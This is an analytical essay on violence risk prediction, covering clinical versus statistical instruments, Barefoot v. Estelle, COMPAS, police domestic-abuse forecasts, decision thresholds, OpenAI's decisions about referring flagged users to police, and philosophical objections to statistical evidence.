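The oldest method is unaided judgement. A psychiatrist or police officer talks to the person, reads the file and forms an opinion. She decides which facts matter and doesn't have to say how much weight she gave each. *Use of risk assessment instruments to predict violence and antisocial behaviour* (Fazel, Singh and colleagues, 2012) reports that structured instruments have mostly replaced this method since the late 1980s, after several studies found little evidence in its favour. By 2012 there were more than 150 such instruments.

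Some tools for predicting violence guide an expert's judgement without replacing it. The HCR-20 (Historical, Clinical, Risk Management) lists 20 items. Ten concern the person's past, such as earlier violence, five concern their present state of mind, and five concern the life they would return to. The assessor rates every item, then uses their own judgement to decide whether the overall risk is low, moderate or high.

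The Violence Risk Appraisal Guide (VRAG), by contrast, is a formula. Canadian researchers built it from the records of about 600 men from a maximum-security psychiatric hospital in Ontario. It assigns points for 12 facts about a man, and the total places him in one of nine groups, each with an estimated probability of violence over the next seven or ten years. Some of the weights are surprising. In the original version, a diagnosis of schizophrenia lowers a man's score, and so does having seriously injured his victim, only because such men in the original sample were less often violent again.

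A prisoner can ask the person who filled in his HCR-20 why she rated him as high risk, but a VRAG rating comes from a formula, so nobody can explain it as their own judgement. Fazel and colleagues found no evidence that formulas predicted violence better or worse than instruments that guide an expert. This doesn't show that the two are equally good, because each group of people in the data had been assessed with only one instrument. Still, it suggests that an agency may not have to choose between accuracy and having an expert who answers for the rating, as long as she works through a fixed list.

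### A court accepts forecasts that are usually wrong

In 1978 a Texas jury convicted Thomas Barefoot of murdering a police officer. Before the court could sentence him to death, the jury had to decide whether there was "a probability" that he would commit more violence and be a continuing threat to society. Two psychiatrists, John Holbrook and James Grigson, testified that he would. Neither had examined him, and they answered questions about a hypothetical man with the same history. Grigson was "100% sure" that such a man would be violent again.

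Barefoot's lawyers later argued that psychiatrists couldn't predict violence well enough to testify about it. A psychologist testifying for him told a federal court that such predictions were wrong two times out of three, and the American Psychiatric Association filed a brief supporting him. The majority of the U.S. Supreme Court observed in *Barefoot v. Estelle* (1983) that nobody claimed psychiatrists were always wrong about future dangerousness, "only most of the time", and upheld the sentence.

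The majority reasoned mainly that jurors may predict a defendant's future without any training, so it would be odd to exclude psychiatrists, and that the defence can expose a bad forecast by cross-examining the expert and calling its own. In practice that protection was weak. The defence called no expert at Barefoot's trial, and Texas law provided $500 to cover both investigation and expert testimony for a defendant who couldn't pay. Justice Harry Blackmun, dissenting in *Barefoot v. Estelle*, wrote that one might accept such testimony in a lawsuit over money, but not when a person's life is at stake. Texas executed Barefoot in 1984. *Their Futures, So Full of Dread* (Perlin and colleagues, 2024) calls the ruling the "most roundly-criticized criminal procedure decision in modern history".

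"Wrong two times out of three" means that about a third of the people psychiatrists expected to become violent did so. Such a forecast can still be useful. If one patient in three with a certain history will attack someone, a hospital has good reason to supervise all of them more closely. Blackmun objected to using such a forecast for an execution, and his objection would apply equally to a formula with the same record.

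### How accurate the instruments are

Structured instruments do only somewhat better on this measure. Fazel and colleagues pooled 73 samples, with nearly 25,000 people in 13 countries, who had been assessed with nine widely used instruments. For those designed to predict violence, and counting a rating of either moderate or high risk as a prediction of violence, they found:

| Group | Result |
|---|---|
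| People who were later violent | 92% had a moderate or high rating |
| People who were not later violent | 36% had a low rating |
| People with a moderate or high rating | 41% were later violent |
| People with a low rating | 91% were not later violent |

Most of the people rated moderate or high risk did nothing violent, as far as the researchers could tell. A hospital that detained everyone in that group would have to hold two or three people to prevent one of them from being violent. The instruments look much better at identifying people who are safe to release, but this is partly because they rate so many people as moderate or high risk, including almost two-thirds of those who were never violent. Fazel and colleagues conclude that the evidence doesn't support using these instruments as the only basis for detention, sentencing or release.

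Another common measure is the chance that a randomly chosen person who was later violent had a higher score than a randomly chosen person who wasn't. Guessing would give 50 per cent, and the median for the violence instruments was 72 per cent. Ogonah, Seyedsalehi and colleagues (2023) carried out a new review, *Violence risk assessment instruments in forensic psychiatric populations*, because the extent and quality of the evidence were still uncertain, although secure hospitals use these tools routinely.

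The best-known dispute about accuracy concerns COMPAS, the commercial tool at issue in the *Loomis* case. In 2018 Julia Dressel and Hany Farid published an experiment in which people recruited online read short descriptions of 1,000 defendants from Broward County, Florida, and predicted whether each would be arrested again within two years. Twenty people judged each defendant. The majority view was right 67 per cent of the time, compared with 65 per cent for COMPAS. A formula that used only a defendant's age and number of previous convictions did as well as either.

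Zhiyuan Lin and colleagues replied in 2020. They repeated the experiment and got nearly the same result when participants learned after each answer whether they were right, as Dressel and Farid's had. Without this feedback, people did clearly worse than the algorithms. The algorithms also did better in three other datasets, and when both sides had more information about each defendant. The reply is the better guide to courts, because judges don't get immediate feedback on their bail decisions. But it doesn't challenge the success of the two-fact formula. A court that wants statistical prediction may be able to use a simple rule that defendants can check by hand, instead of a commercial product whose workings the company keeps secret.

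COMPAS also shows that the same errors can look fair or unfair depending on how we count them. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that, among Broward County defendants who were not arrested again, COMPAS had given a medium or high score to 45 per cent of Black defendants and 23 per cent of white ones. The company answered that a given score meant about the same chance of rearrest whatever the defendant's race. Both descriptions can be true, because the two groups' recorded rearrest rates differed. For example, a tool might be right about 70 per cent of the people who will be arrested again and 70 per cent of those who won't, in two groups with rearrest rates of 20 and 40 per cent. Its error rates are equal, but a warning means a 37 per cent chance of rearrest in the first group and 61 per cent in the second. When rearrest rates differ, only a perfect tool can be equal in both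 respects, so someone has to choose which kind of equality matters more. Arrests also depend on where the police look for crime, and no choice of formula can correct for that.

### Police forecasts of domestic abuse

In England and Wales, police officers who attend a domestic abuse call have to assess the risk of serious further abuse. Many forces have used a questionnaire called DASH to structure this judgement. The officers, who are not specialists in prediction, then grade the case themselves under pressure.

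Grogger, Jordan and Kirchmaier (2026), in *Explaining the Predictive Performance of Police in Cases of Domestic Abuse*, find that officers predict poorly, in some cases worse than chance. Accuracy is difficult to measure because when an officer grades a case as high risk, the police may protect the victim and prevent the attack, which makes the forecast look wrong. Performance was still poor after the researchers adjusted for this. The officers' errors fitted familiar patterns, such as overreacting to some facts, considering only some of the evidence, and judging a case by how closely it resembled a typical one.

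The study also provides some of the evidence that Grove and Meehl lacked on when experts are right to make exceptions. Grogger and colleagues find that more skilled officers use information from outside the questionnaire to improve their predictions, while less skilled officers use it in ways that make theirs worse. Letting officers depart from the questionnaire therefore helps some victims and endangers others. A police force could allow only its better forecasters to do so, but it would first have to track how accurate each officer's predictions are.

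The Centre for Economic Performance, a research centre at the London School of Economics, reports an earlier analysis in which 1,917 of 16,203 domestic abuse cases led to a repeat attack. Grogger (2024) explains that the data come from Greater Manchester Police and that a repeat attack means another call within 12 months about serious violence or a sexual offence. The DASH assessments had failed to mark 1,702 of the 1,917 cases as high risk, so they caught about one in nine. Machine-learning models that used criminal histories could have identified up to 1,234 of the missed cases.

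Any method will catch more attacks if it flags more people, so the number caught is not enough to compare methods. Grogger, Gupta and colleagues (2021), in *Comparing Conventional and Machine-Learning Approaches to Risk Assessment in Domestic Abuse Cases*, find that models based on two years of criminal history do better than the police protocol, and that adding the questionnaire's answers improves them little. But they recommend using the models only to decide which calls to answer first, followed by a more sensitive instrument to separate true alarms from false ones. *Beyond physical violence* (2026) sets out to develop a newer tool, Lizzy, which combines a points-based approach with machine learning to predict whether German women whose partners have attacked them will become victims again.

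### Why most warnings are false

False alarms are hard to avoid when the event is rare. Suppose 10,000 people come before the courts, 5 per cent of them will be violent if released, and a tool is right about 70 per cent of the people in each group:

| | Will be violent | Will not be violent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 350 | 2,850 | 3,200 |
| Cleared | 150 | 6,650 | 6,800 |
| Total | 500 | 9,500 | 10,000 |

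Only 350 of the 3,200 people flagged are dangerous, which is 10.9 per cent. A judge told that the tool is "70 per cent accurate" may well wrongly assume that a flagged defendant has a 70 per cent chance of being violent. Even a tool that was right about 90 per cent of each group would flag 450 dangerous people and 950 harmless ones.

The figures from Fazel and colleagues look better than this because violence was much more common among the people they studied. The median rate for the violence instruments was 32 per cent, compared with 5 per cent here. If a court used the same instruments on our 10,000 people, with the same success rates, they would flag 460 of the dangerous people and 6,080 of the others, so only 7 per cent of the warnings would be correct. An instrument tested in a secure hospital can therefore mislead a court that uses it on ordinary defendants, even if its success rates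 do not change.

Overall accuracy is a poor guide too. The tool in the table is right about 7,000 people out of 10,000. A judge who released everyone would be right about 9,500 but would miss all 500 attacks. Few people would call her the better forecaster, because most people think that failing to prevent an attack is worse than detaining someone needlessly. To compare her with the tool, we have to decide how much worse it is.

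### Where to draw the line

Decision theory turns the answer into a threshold. Let *p* be the probability that a man will be violent if the court releases him, *F* the cost of a false positive, and *M* the cost of a miss, or false negative. Releasing him has an expected cost of *pM*, the chance of an attack multiplied by how bad it would be. Detaining him has an expected cost of (1 − *p*)*F*, the chance that he is harmless multiplied by the cost of locking up a harmless man. Detention does less expected harm when

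*pM* > (1 − *p*)*F*

which is the same as

*p* > *F* / (*F* + *M*)

Only the ratio of the two costs matters:

| A miss compared with a needless detention | Detain if the probability is above |
|---|---|
| A tenth as bad | 91% |
| Equally bad | 50% |
| Twice as bad | 33% |
| Ten times as bad | 9% |
| A hundred times as bad | 1% |

Detaining a man only when he is more likely than not to be violent is the correct standard only if the two errors are equally bad. Many people would support this standard, and it sounds neutral, but someone who thinks a murder is much worse than a month in jail for an innocent person can't consistently hold it unless she has some other reason for protecting the innocent person. The first row matches the English jurist William Blackstone's famous maxim that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. A legal system could thus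 require near certainty to convict a man of a crime but only a 9 per cent chance of future violence to detain him.

In the example, the flagged group's 10.9 per cent is just above the threshold of 9 per cent. If a miss is ten times as bad as a needless detention, jailing all 3,200 people does 2,850 units of harm and prevents 3,500. If a miss is only five times as bad, jailing them prevents 1,750 units, and the court should let them all go. The harm done and the harm prevented are equal at a ratio of about eight. The liberty of more than three thousand people therefore depends on a ratio that isn't a fact about any of them and that research on violence can't establish.

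The formula leaves out the harm of detaining a man who would have been violent, although he loses his liberty for something he hasn't done yet. If we include that harm, detention is worth it only when *p* is greater than *F*/*M*, which raises the threshold for a ratio of ten from 9 to 10 per cent. The formula also assumes that detention works and that a court may trade one person's liberty against another's safety, both of which are debatable. Someone who rejects that trade will reject every threshold, but they should object just as strongly to a psychiatrist's forecast, since she makes the same trade.

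The threshold also depends on what the court plans to do, so the same forecast can be good enough for one purpose and not another. Giving a man a counsellor's phone number hardly burdens him, so it makes sense even when the probability of violence is very low. Executing him takes his life, and if he would otherwise be in prison until he died, it prevents only the violence he might commit there. This is the best way to understand Blackmun's dissent.

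An expert who calls someone "dangerous" has applied some threshold, but she may never have put a number on it, in which case nobody can make her reveal one. The Texas statute was just as vague. It required the state to prove "a probability" of violence beyond a reasonable doubt. A juror who thought the chance was 10 per cent and one who thought it was 60 per cent could both be certain that there was a probability, and neither had to say what they meant by it.

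Somebody has to choose a formula's cut-off, and this can make an institution more answerable than relying on an expert does, because a defendant can ask why the line is at 9 per cent and not 20. That advantage disappears if the agency reports only a label such as "high risk", because the judge doesn't know whether it means a one in two chance of violence or one in ten. Singh, Fazel and colleagues note in *Rates of violence in patients classified as high risk* that the rate of violence among people given this label is uncertain and that studies frequently leave it out.

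A tool's developers know how often it errs, but this gives them no special authority to decide how many harmless people a town should jail to prevent one assault. A legislature or a court should set that ratio in public and defend it. If it keeps the supplier's cut-off, it has still decided how to weigh the two errors and should answer for that decision too.

### Why the blame is lopsided

Suppose the court jails all 3,200 flagged people and releases the rest. It makes 3,000 mistakes. It releases 150 people who go on to commit violent crimes, and journalists can find out who signed the release papers. It also jails 2,850 people who would not have been violent, and no one can tell them apart from the 350 who would have been.

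This gives officials a strong reason to be too cautious. A judge might believe that a miss is ten times as bad as a needless detention, but expect to take the blame for every miss and for only one needless detention in a hundred. If she cares only about blame, a miss counts a thousand times as much as a needless detention, and her threshold falls to about 0.1 per cent. Even the people the tool clears have a 2.2 per cent chance of being violent, so she would jail all 10,000. Real judges don't go that far, because jails fill up and most judges have a conscience, but the fear of blame still pushes them towards detaining more people.

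False positives become visible only when people judged dangerous leave secure confinement. In 1966 a Supreme Court ruling led New York to move nearly a thousand patients from its hospitals for the criminally insane to ordinary hospitals, for which psychiatrists had considered them too dangerous. Henry Steadman and Joseph Cocozza followed the patients and found that only about a fifth assaulted anyone in the next four years.

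The foreword to Texas Defender Service's *Deadly Speculation*, a report on forecasts of danger in Texas death penalty cases, gives a more uncomfortable example. Gerald Mason murdered two California police officers while fleeing from a kidnapping and rape. He then avoided arrest for nearly 46 years, during which everyone took him for a law-abiding man. An expert examining him after the murders would probably have called him a continuing threat. If the police had caught him at once, he would have spent those years in prison or been executed, and the forecast would have looked sound. He deserved punishment for his crimes, but his later life is some evidence against the forecast, and that evidence exists only because he avoided arrest.

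A formula can apply the same threshold the day after a murder, but the officials who choose the threshold may lower it because of publicity about one notorious case. A partial remedy is to publish the expected number of false positives alongside the misses. Nobody can identify the 2,850 false positives individually, but anyone who knows the tool's success rates and the base rate (how common violence is in the whole group) can calculate how many there are.

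### Responsibility for refusing the formula

Meehl and Dawes thought that people who reject statistical prediction are mistaken about which choice is irresponsible. In 1986 Meehl wrote that it is unethical to forecast something important about a criminal or a patient by a less accurate method when a more accurate one is available, even if the less accurate method feels warmer to the forecaster. On this view, a parole board that refuses a more accurate formula is responsible for the additional mistakes that follow, including any release of someone who goes on to commit murder.

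The argument fits the usual conditions for blame quite well. A board that knows the record and can change its method meets both the knowledge and the control conditions. It can't predict who the extra victims will be, but the driver with epilepsy couldn't predict the victims either. The attackers are to blame for their own crimes, but that doesn't excuse the board, just as a burglar's guilt doesn't excuse a guard who sleeps through the burglary. The argument is less fair to an officer whose department chooses her method.

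Its weak point is the phrase "more accurate". Compare three ways of deciding whom to detain among the same 10,000 people. The formula is the one already described. The first expert is right about 60 per cent of each group. The second is reluctant to detain, and flags half of the dangerous people and a fifth of the harmless ones:

| Method | Missed attacks | Needless detentions | Total errors | Cost if a miss is ten times as bad |
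|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formula | 150 | 2,850 | 3,000 | 4,350 |
| First expert | 200 | 3,800 | 4,000 | 5,800 |
| Reluctant expert | 250 | 1,900 | 2,150 | 4,400 |

Meehl and Dawes are plainly right about the first expert. Keeping him means 50 more attacks and 950 more needless detentions, and a board that prefers him owes both sets of people an explanation. The reluctant expert makes fewer errors than the formula but allows 100 more attacks. If a miss is ten times as bad as a needless detention, the two methods are almost equally good, and if it is five times as bad, the expert is better. A board that keeps him may just care more about liberty than the formula's designers did, and hasn't necessarily refused a more accurate method. But it could also get fewer detentions by raising the formula's cut-off, so it ought to compare him with that version before deciding.

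The argument also depends on the facts in each setting. Statistical prediction and experts tie in about half of all comparisons, and where they tie, relying on experts causes no extra errors to answer for. Courts that use a structured instrument like the HCR-20 may make no more errors by refusing the VRAG. The argument is much stronger in the Manchester case. A police force that knew its assessments missed eight attacks in nine, and that a model using records it already held could predict many of them, would need a very good reason to carry on as before.

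Someone might still have such a reason. Criminal courts sometimes exclude reliable evidence because the police obtained it illegally, and they accept that some guilty people will go free as a result. People who would accept more errors to keep a human judge could defend their view similarly. But Meehl and Dawes show that this choice has victims too, and that the people who make it should say roughly how many victims they would accept.

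### The account OpenAI did not report

Technology companies now make similar forecasts about their users. In June 2025, an automated system at OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, flagged the account of a user who had described scenes of gun violence over several days. According to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026), Canadian police alleged in February 2026 that this user, an 18-year-old, had killed eight people and injured about 25 in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, before taking her own life.

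Ann O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, wrote to a Canadian minister that after the warning, people had reviewed the account to decide whether to ban it and whether to tell the police. They banned it, but did not find the "credible and imminent planning" that the company then required for a referral. About a dozen employees discussed alerting the police before management decided against it, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI staff debated alerting Canadian police about violent ChatGPT logs*, which cites the *Wall Street Journal*. The user later opened a second account, which OpenAI discovered only after the police had named her.

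There is no responsibility gap here, because an algorithm produced the alert and people with the time and authority to act on it chose not to. Whether they chose badly is harder to establish than it seems after the attack. Their choice should be judged by what they could have known in June 2025, which depends on how many other users had written similar things and harmed nobody. Suppose a company has 100 million users, of whom 100 will commit a serious attack, and its detection system classifies 99.9 per cent of each group correctly. The system would flag nearly all of the attackers and about 100,000 other people, so only about one alert in a thousand would be correct.

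Human review is supposed to raise those odds. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) says that trained staff read flagged conversations in context and pass on the most serious for a more thorough investigation, and that the company notifies the police when it finds "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others". But the reviewers may not have enough time. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that can't keep up with the disturbing material among millions of messages.

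Under the threshold formula, the original criterion seems too strict for deciding whether to report someone to the police. Credible and imminent planning might be a sensible standard for an arrest, but a report only asks someone with more information to look into the case. If a missed massacre is thousands of times worse than an unnecessary visit, a probability well under 1 per cent would justify a report. In this case the police did have more information. Israel National News reports that local officers had visited the user's home several times over mental health concerns and had temporarily removed firearms. This makes it more plausible that a report would have helped, but it also shows that the police already had reasons to worry and had not been able to prevent the attack.

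OpenAI has since lowered its threshold for referring accounts to the police. O'Leary wrote that a user no longer has to reveal a target, a method and a time, and that the company would refer the same account if it found it today. In April 2026 its chief executive, Sam Altman, said he was "deeply sorry" that it had not alerted the police (Futurism, *Too Little, Too Late*). The lawsuits that followed are partly about who made that decision. *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (Bond, 2026) reports an allegation that the company's global affairs team overruled recommendations to alert the police, which OpenAI denies. British Columbia's government has also sued, asserting that "one telephone call" could have prevented the killings (Owen, 2026, *B.C. sues OpenAI, says one call could have prevented Tumbler Ridge mass shooting*).

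Nobody has sued on behalf of the users who will be reported to the police for no good reason under a lower threshold. OpenAI made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September 2026 (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*). Some clearly involved serious wrongdoing. A Florida man who had told ChatGPT that he would kill his former girlfriend pleaded guilty after OpenAI reported him to the FBI, and a court gave him eight years' probation, according to Park Ji-eun (2026) of the South Korean news site iNews24. His lawyer said he had owned no guns, so even in this case we can't know whether he would have killed her.

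Another referral had much more serious consequences than a visit. Rijo describes a Brazilian farmer who allegedly spent two months discussing with ChatGPT his plans to murder his eight-year-old son and attack the police. He spent 54 days in custody before a court released him in August with an electronic tag and an order to stay away from the boy. He denies guilt, and his lawyer objects that OpenAI gave investigators only his messages, not ChatGPT's replies. The referral may have saved the boy, but the farmer may have been held for nearly two months over a fantasy, and it is difficult to imagine what evidence could ever prove that he would not have acted on it.

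OpenAI says its referrals are disrupting violent plots, but it has not disclosed how many led to an arrest or how many came to nothing. It has promised safety reports every six months from early 2027 but has not said which figures they will include. Until it publishes those numbers, people outside the company can't tell how many false alarms it is willing to accept for each attack it might prevent.

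## Being judged as an individual rather than as a member of a group

Suppose a parole board keeps a man in prison because of his risk score. He might accept that the formula is accurate and still feel wronged, because the score only measures how often other men with a similar record committed new crimes. The Prindle Institute, an American ethics centre, describes the worry that this amounts to "punishing me for something others have done".

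The complaint is that it is wrong to restrict someone because people who resemble him have offended. This can mean that the evidence is too weak, since most people flagged by tools for predicting violence turn out to be harmless. A more accurate formula would partly answer that objection. The complaint can also mean that the evidence is of the wrong kind, because statistics about other men, however accurate, show nothing about this one. Or it can mean that the forecast is disrespectful, because it treats his behaviour as a natural event, although he can decide to stay out of trouble.

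### A thousand spectators and ten tickets

Philosophers test whether statistics are the wrong kind of evidence by using a case in which the statistics are very strong. A thousand people watch an event at a stadium that sold only ten tickets, so 990 of them got in without paying. The stadium sues one spectator, John, and its only evidence is these numbers, which make it 99 per cent likely that he gatecrashed. Enoch, Spectre and Fisher (2012) discuss this version of L. Jonathan Cohen's puzzle in *Statistical Evidence, Sensitivity, and the Legal Value of Knowledge*. In Cohen's original, 499 of the 1,000 people at a rodeo had paid, which makes it just more likely than not that any given spectator hadn't. A civil court normally requires no more than that, yet it seems absurd that the organisers could sue all 1,000 people and win every case.

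Most people think John should win. The risk of error can't be the whole reason, because they would accept a video of him climbing the fence as proof even if such videos led to the wrong verdict one time in a hundred. Amit Pundik's *Statistical evidence and individual litigants* makes the same point with two football fans. A verdict against either fan has a one in ten chance of being mistaken, but it seems wrong only for the fan against whom the sole evidence is ticket sales.

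People who aren't philosophers have this intuition too. In 1992 the psychologist Gary Wells asked people about a bus company on trial for killing a woman's dog. *Expectations of how machines use individuating information and base-rates* (English, Denison and Friedman, 2022) reports that in his first experiment, 67 per cent of participants would have found against the company if a witness who was right 80 per cent of the time had identified its bus, but only 8 per cent would have done so if the company ran 80 per cent of the buses in the area. Participants thought the company was equally likely to be responsible in both cases. Later studies found smaller gaps.

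Enoch and colleagues explain the difference by what they call sensitivity. A belief is sensitive if the person probably wouldn't hold it if it were false. If John had bought a ticket, there would probably be no video of him on the fence, so a court that relied on videos would not have found against him. A court that relied on ticket numbers still would have, because those numbers would have been almost exactly the same. Sensitivity also explains a puzzle about lotteries. Someone whose ticket has one chance in a million of winning doesn't know that it has lost until she reads the result in a newspaper, even if the newspaper is as likely to be wrong as she would be if she just assumed she had lost.

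The philosopher Martin Smith offers a related explanation. If the video wrongly implicates John, something must have caused the error, such as a mix-up of tapes. If the ticket numbers wrongly implicate him, the error needs no explanation, because everyone knew that ten spectators had paid.

Neither point shows that courts should refuse statistics. Enoch and colleagues ask whether you would want your children to live under a legal system that convicts only on sensitive evidence or one that convicts fewer innocent people. They would choose fewer wrongful convictions, and it is hard to disagree, since an innocent person suffers just as much whichever kind of evidence led to the conviction. They therefore object to statistical evidence because of the incentives it creates. As John walks up to the stadium, he knows that a court relying on ticket sales will find against him whether or not he pays,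 so he might as well climb the fence. They have since repeated, in *Does Legal Epistemology Rest on a Mistake?*, that only the incentive argument supports conclusions about the law. Geddes (2022), in *The Death of the Legal Subject*, adds that John's decision to buy a ticket would become meaningless, because the court would punish him for what other people did.

This is a good reason to ignore the ticket numbers, but it applies unevenly to risk scores. Few people refrain from assault because they have worked out how a court would weigh the evidence. But a prisoner may well learn what goes into his score. If it contains only facts he can't change, such as his age at first arrest, nothing he does in prison will improve his chances. The three-fact formula from the Pennsylvania parole study counted breaches of prison rules over the past year, so it would give him a reason to follow them. The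 incentive argument therefore favours some formulas over others, and doesn't rule them all out.

Courts have not settled whether statistical evidence alone is enough to rule against someone. Enoch and Fisher (2013), in *Statistical Evidence*, contrast two American cases. In *Smith v. Rapid Transit* (1945), a Massachusetts court refused to hold a bus company liable on "mathematical chances". A Michigan appeal court later presumed that Hertz owned a yellow truck that had caused an accident, because the truck bore a Hertz logo and Hertz owned 90 per cent of such trucks. Most American courts also accept DNA evidence, which depends on how rare a genetic profile is. Ross (2021), in *Rehabilitating Statistical Evidence*, notes that DNA profiling increasingly confronts courts with purely statistical evidence. In a separate paper on civil law, Ross argues that refusing bare statistics can do victims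 a serious injustice. For example, someone injured by a drug that several companies made may be unable to show whose pills she took.

### A fair share of the law's burdens

The complaint about respect applies even when the evidence is good. The legal philosopher Antony Duff argues that we must treat a citizen as someone who determines his own actions, and may not call him dangerous until his own criminal conduct has shown that he is. The philosopher Renée Jorgensen, in *Algorithms and the Individual in Criminal Law*, finds this incomplete. A court sentencing a burglar has already established that he broke the law, so Duff's principle would still let it add years to his sentence because of what other burglars did.

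Jorgensen suggests instead that treating people as individuals means giving each of them a fair share of the benefits and burdens of the law. Crimes by other people don't weaken my claim that the state should leave me alone, even if we grew up on the same street. To justify jailing me, the state can't just point to a lower crime rate overall. It needs a justification that it could give to me. Jorgensen does not object to statistics as such, but she argues that police and courts may use a fact to predict crime only if it meets three conditions:

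- *Control.* People can choose whether the fact is true of them, and have a real chance of avoiding it.
- *Transparency.* The public knows that the fact counts against people, and roughly how.
- *Burdens.* If the fact brings extra burdens that people can't avoid, the same people get benefits that outweigh them.

These conditions exclude age, sex and race, which nobody chooses. They also exclude neighbourhood, income, education and previous contact with the police, which are signs of disadvantage. Without the point for his age, the 19-year-old whom the Public Safety Assessment flagged as a risk for violence would have had three points instead of four and would not have been flagged.

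Officials sometimes want to keep predictors secret so that criminals can't avoid them. Jorgensen replies that if a behaviour is closely tied to crime, such as buying large quantities of ammonium nitrate fertiliser, the state should be glad when people avoid it. She also objects that a machine learning system that discovers a surprising pattern resembles a retroactive law, because it attaches criminal significance to something that seemed harmless when people did it.

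Jorgensen explains how a risk score can be both accurate and unfair, but following her argument would make scores somewhat less accurate. Age is one of the two facts in the simple formula that matched COMPAS's accuracy, and she accepts that the facts her conditions allow may not predict well enough to be worth using.

Leaving out a fact also doesn't stop people from suffering for what others do. Suppose 100 young men and 100 older men have the same convictions, and 30 of the young men and 10 of the older men will commit a violent crime if released. A court that jails anyone with a risk above 15 per cent will jail only the young men if it takes age into account. If it ignores age, all 200 have a risk of 20 per cent and it jails them all, so the older men lose their liberty because of what younger men do. With a threshold of 25 per cent, ignoring age would free everyone, and victims would suffer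 30 more attacks than if the court considered age.

Jorgensen would not jail the older men either, because they get nothing from it that outweighs the loss of their liberty. She concludes that her conditions rule out the most common uses of risk tools for bail and street crime, but may permit them for financial fraud, where suspects are usually better off and extra scrutiny is little more than a nuisance. But her argument is an objection to detaining people on the basis of a forecast, so it applies equally to a judge who does so without a formula. She also applies it to cash bail, which burdens the poor most heavily. The median bail in the United States is $10,000, about eight months' income for the typical person in jail awaiting trial.

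### Experts generalise too

The usual reply to the complaint is that all prediction generalises. We believe a witness because witnesses are usually right. A psychiatrist who thinks a patient is dangerous compares him with earlier patients, even if she couldn't say which ones. The psychiatrists in the Barefoot case openly described a type of man. An expert who replaces the formula still judges the prisoner as a member of a group, and the main difference is that nobody has to say which group.

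This is a convincing answer to anyone who thinks statistics are the wrong kind of evidence for a forecast, because every forecast relies on what has happened in other cases. It doesn't address Jorgensen's objection, which is to the use of particular facts, not to generalising.

A finer model would treat people somewhat more individually, as defenders of algorithms also say, because it would use more facts about each person. But it would still have to estimate a man's risk from people who differ from him, since 20 yes-or-no facts already allow more than a million combinations, more than the number of prisoners in almost any country. More facts don't guarantee better forecasts either. COMPAS can use as many as 137 and does no better than the two-fact formula. Most risk tools in use are also not these finer models. *Man and machine* (2026) reports that most tools around the world still appear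 to rely on older statistical methods.

Language models can supply a different sort of fact, drawn from a person's own writing. *Recidivism Prediction, Peer Effect Estimation, and Prediction-Powered Inference with LLM Text Measures* (2025) describes low-security correctional facilities whose ordinary records were little help in predicting who would reoffend. Measures that a language model extracted from the residents' written exchanges predicted reoffending much better. A resident's own words are certainly about him and not just about people like him. But he may stop writing freely if he knows a program is searching his messages for signs of future crime. Jorgensen cites the legal scholar Barbara Underwood's warning against using behaviour that people generally regard as private, even when they can control that behaviour.

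### Verdicts, forecasts and quarantine

The gatecrasher case is about the past. John either paid or he didn't, and a court that finds against him declares that he didn't. Enoch and colleagues mention the possibility that blame requires knowledge. This would explain why a 99 per cent probability isn't enough, because the court would be blaming John for something it doesn't know he did.

Forecasting what a man might do need not mean accusing him of anything. A court that knows only his record can correctly put his risk at 30 per cent even if he will do nothing. At a bail hearing the court has to establish how large the risk is, so statistics bear directly on the question. The intuition about John therefore doesn't show that forecasts rest on the wrong kind of evidence. That intuition becomes relevant again when a judge uses a forecast to lengthen a sentence, because the state uses prison to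 condemn crimes and the extra months look like condemnation for a crime that hasn't happened.

Quarantine restricts people without condemning them. Suppose health officials order a traveller to stay at home for two weeks because she sat near an infected passenger, and one in 20 people in her position falls ill. They are restricting her because she belongs to a group that she did nothing wrong to join. Most people would accept this if the disease were serious enough. She could still object that the evidence was too weak, especially if the risk were one in a million. But the officials haven't accused her of anything, and they haven't insulted her power to choose, because people don't choose to be infectious. Jorgensen's control condition would forbid the order if it applied here, but Jorgensen proposes it only for criminal law, and this example suggests that the limit is right.

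A state could try to detain dangerous people the way it quarantines travellers, in comfortable rooms, on full pay and with no criminal record. That would remove much of the insult, but not all of it. A traveller can spread a virus without doing wrong, but a man detained as dangerous will be violent only if he chooses to be, so the state is assuming that he might choose badly. That assumption isn't always disrespectful. People often predict their friends' choices, and Jorgensen is not convinced that a prediction is an affront in itself. The man has a much stronger complaint if nothing he does can change the forecast. A traveller can go out again after two weeks, but a man whose score depends entirely on his past may have no way to lower it.

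### What people expect a machine to miss

Psychologists have found a similar worry among patients, that a machine will treat every case alike and overlook what is distinctive about theirs. Longoni, Bonezzi and Morewedge called this uniqueness neglect in 2019. According to English and colleagues' summary of the findings, people rated computerised medical practitioners as less able than human ones to recognise what was unique about their condition. They were also reluctant to recommend a computer for other patients described as having unique conditions. This fits Qin and colleagues' finding that people resist AI when a task seems to call for personal treatment.

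The worry about being judged as a member of a group is partly about accuracy, and that part is often mistaken. Someone who thinks the formula doesn't fit her is in the same position as an expert who wants to overrule it, and experts who overrule formulas are not more accurate overall. But a patient who wants her doctor to take an interest in her as a person isn't making a claim about accuracy.

In six experiments, English and colleagues asked 2,664 American participants to predict how a human judge and a computer judge would decide a case on limited evidence. In the first four, a bus had killed a woman's dog, as in Wells's research. The evidence against the bus company was either witness testimony or the company's share of the local buses. With either kind of evidence, participants thought the computer was more likely than the human judge to find against the company. In the second experiment,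 for example, they rated the likelihood of a conviction at 5.3 out of 7 for the computer, 4.6 for the human, and 4.4 if they were the judge themselves.

The researchers had also predicted that people would expect a computer to ignore the difference between a witness and a market share. The first four experiments didn't support this, but the last two, about a taxi company, did in part. The figures show how much more likely participants thought a judge was to act on a witness's word than on the company's share of the taxis, in points on a seven-point scale:

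| Experiment | Human judge | Computer judge |
|---|---|---|
| Fifth, text only | +0.53 | −0.14 |
| Sixth, text only | +0.72 | +0.05 |
| Sixth, with cartoons of the judges | +0.76 | +0.47 |

When participants only read about the case, they expected the human to care about the kind of evidence and the computer not to. A cartoon of the computer largely removed this difference, perhaps because it made the case seem like a story in which computers think like people. The first four experiments had all used cartoons.

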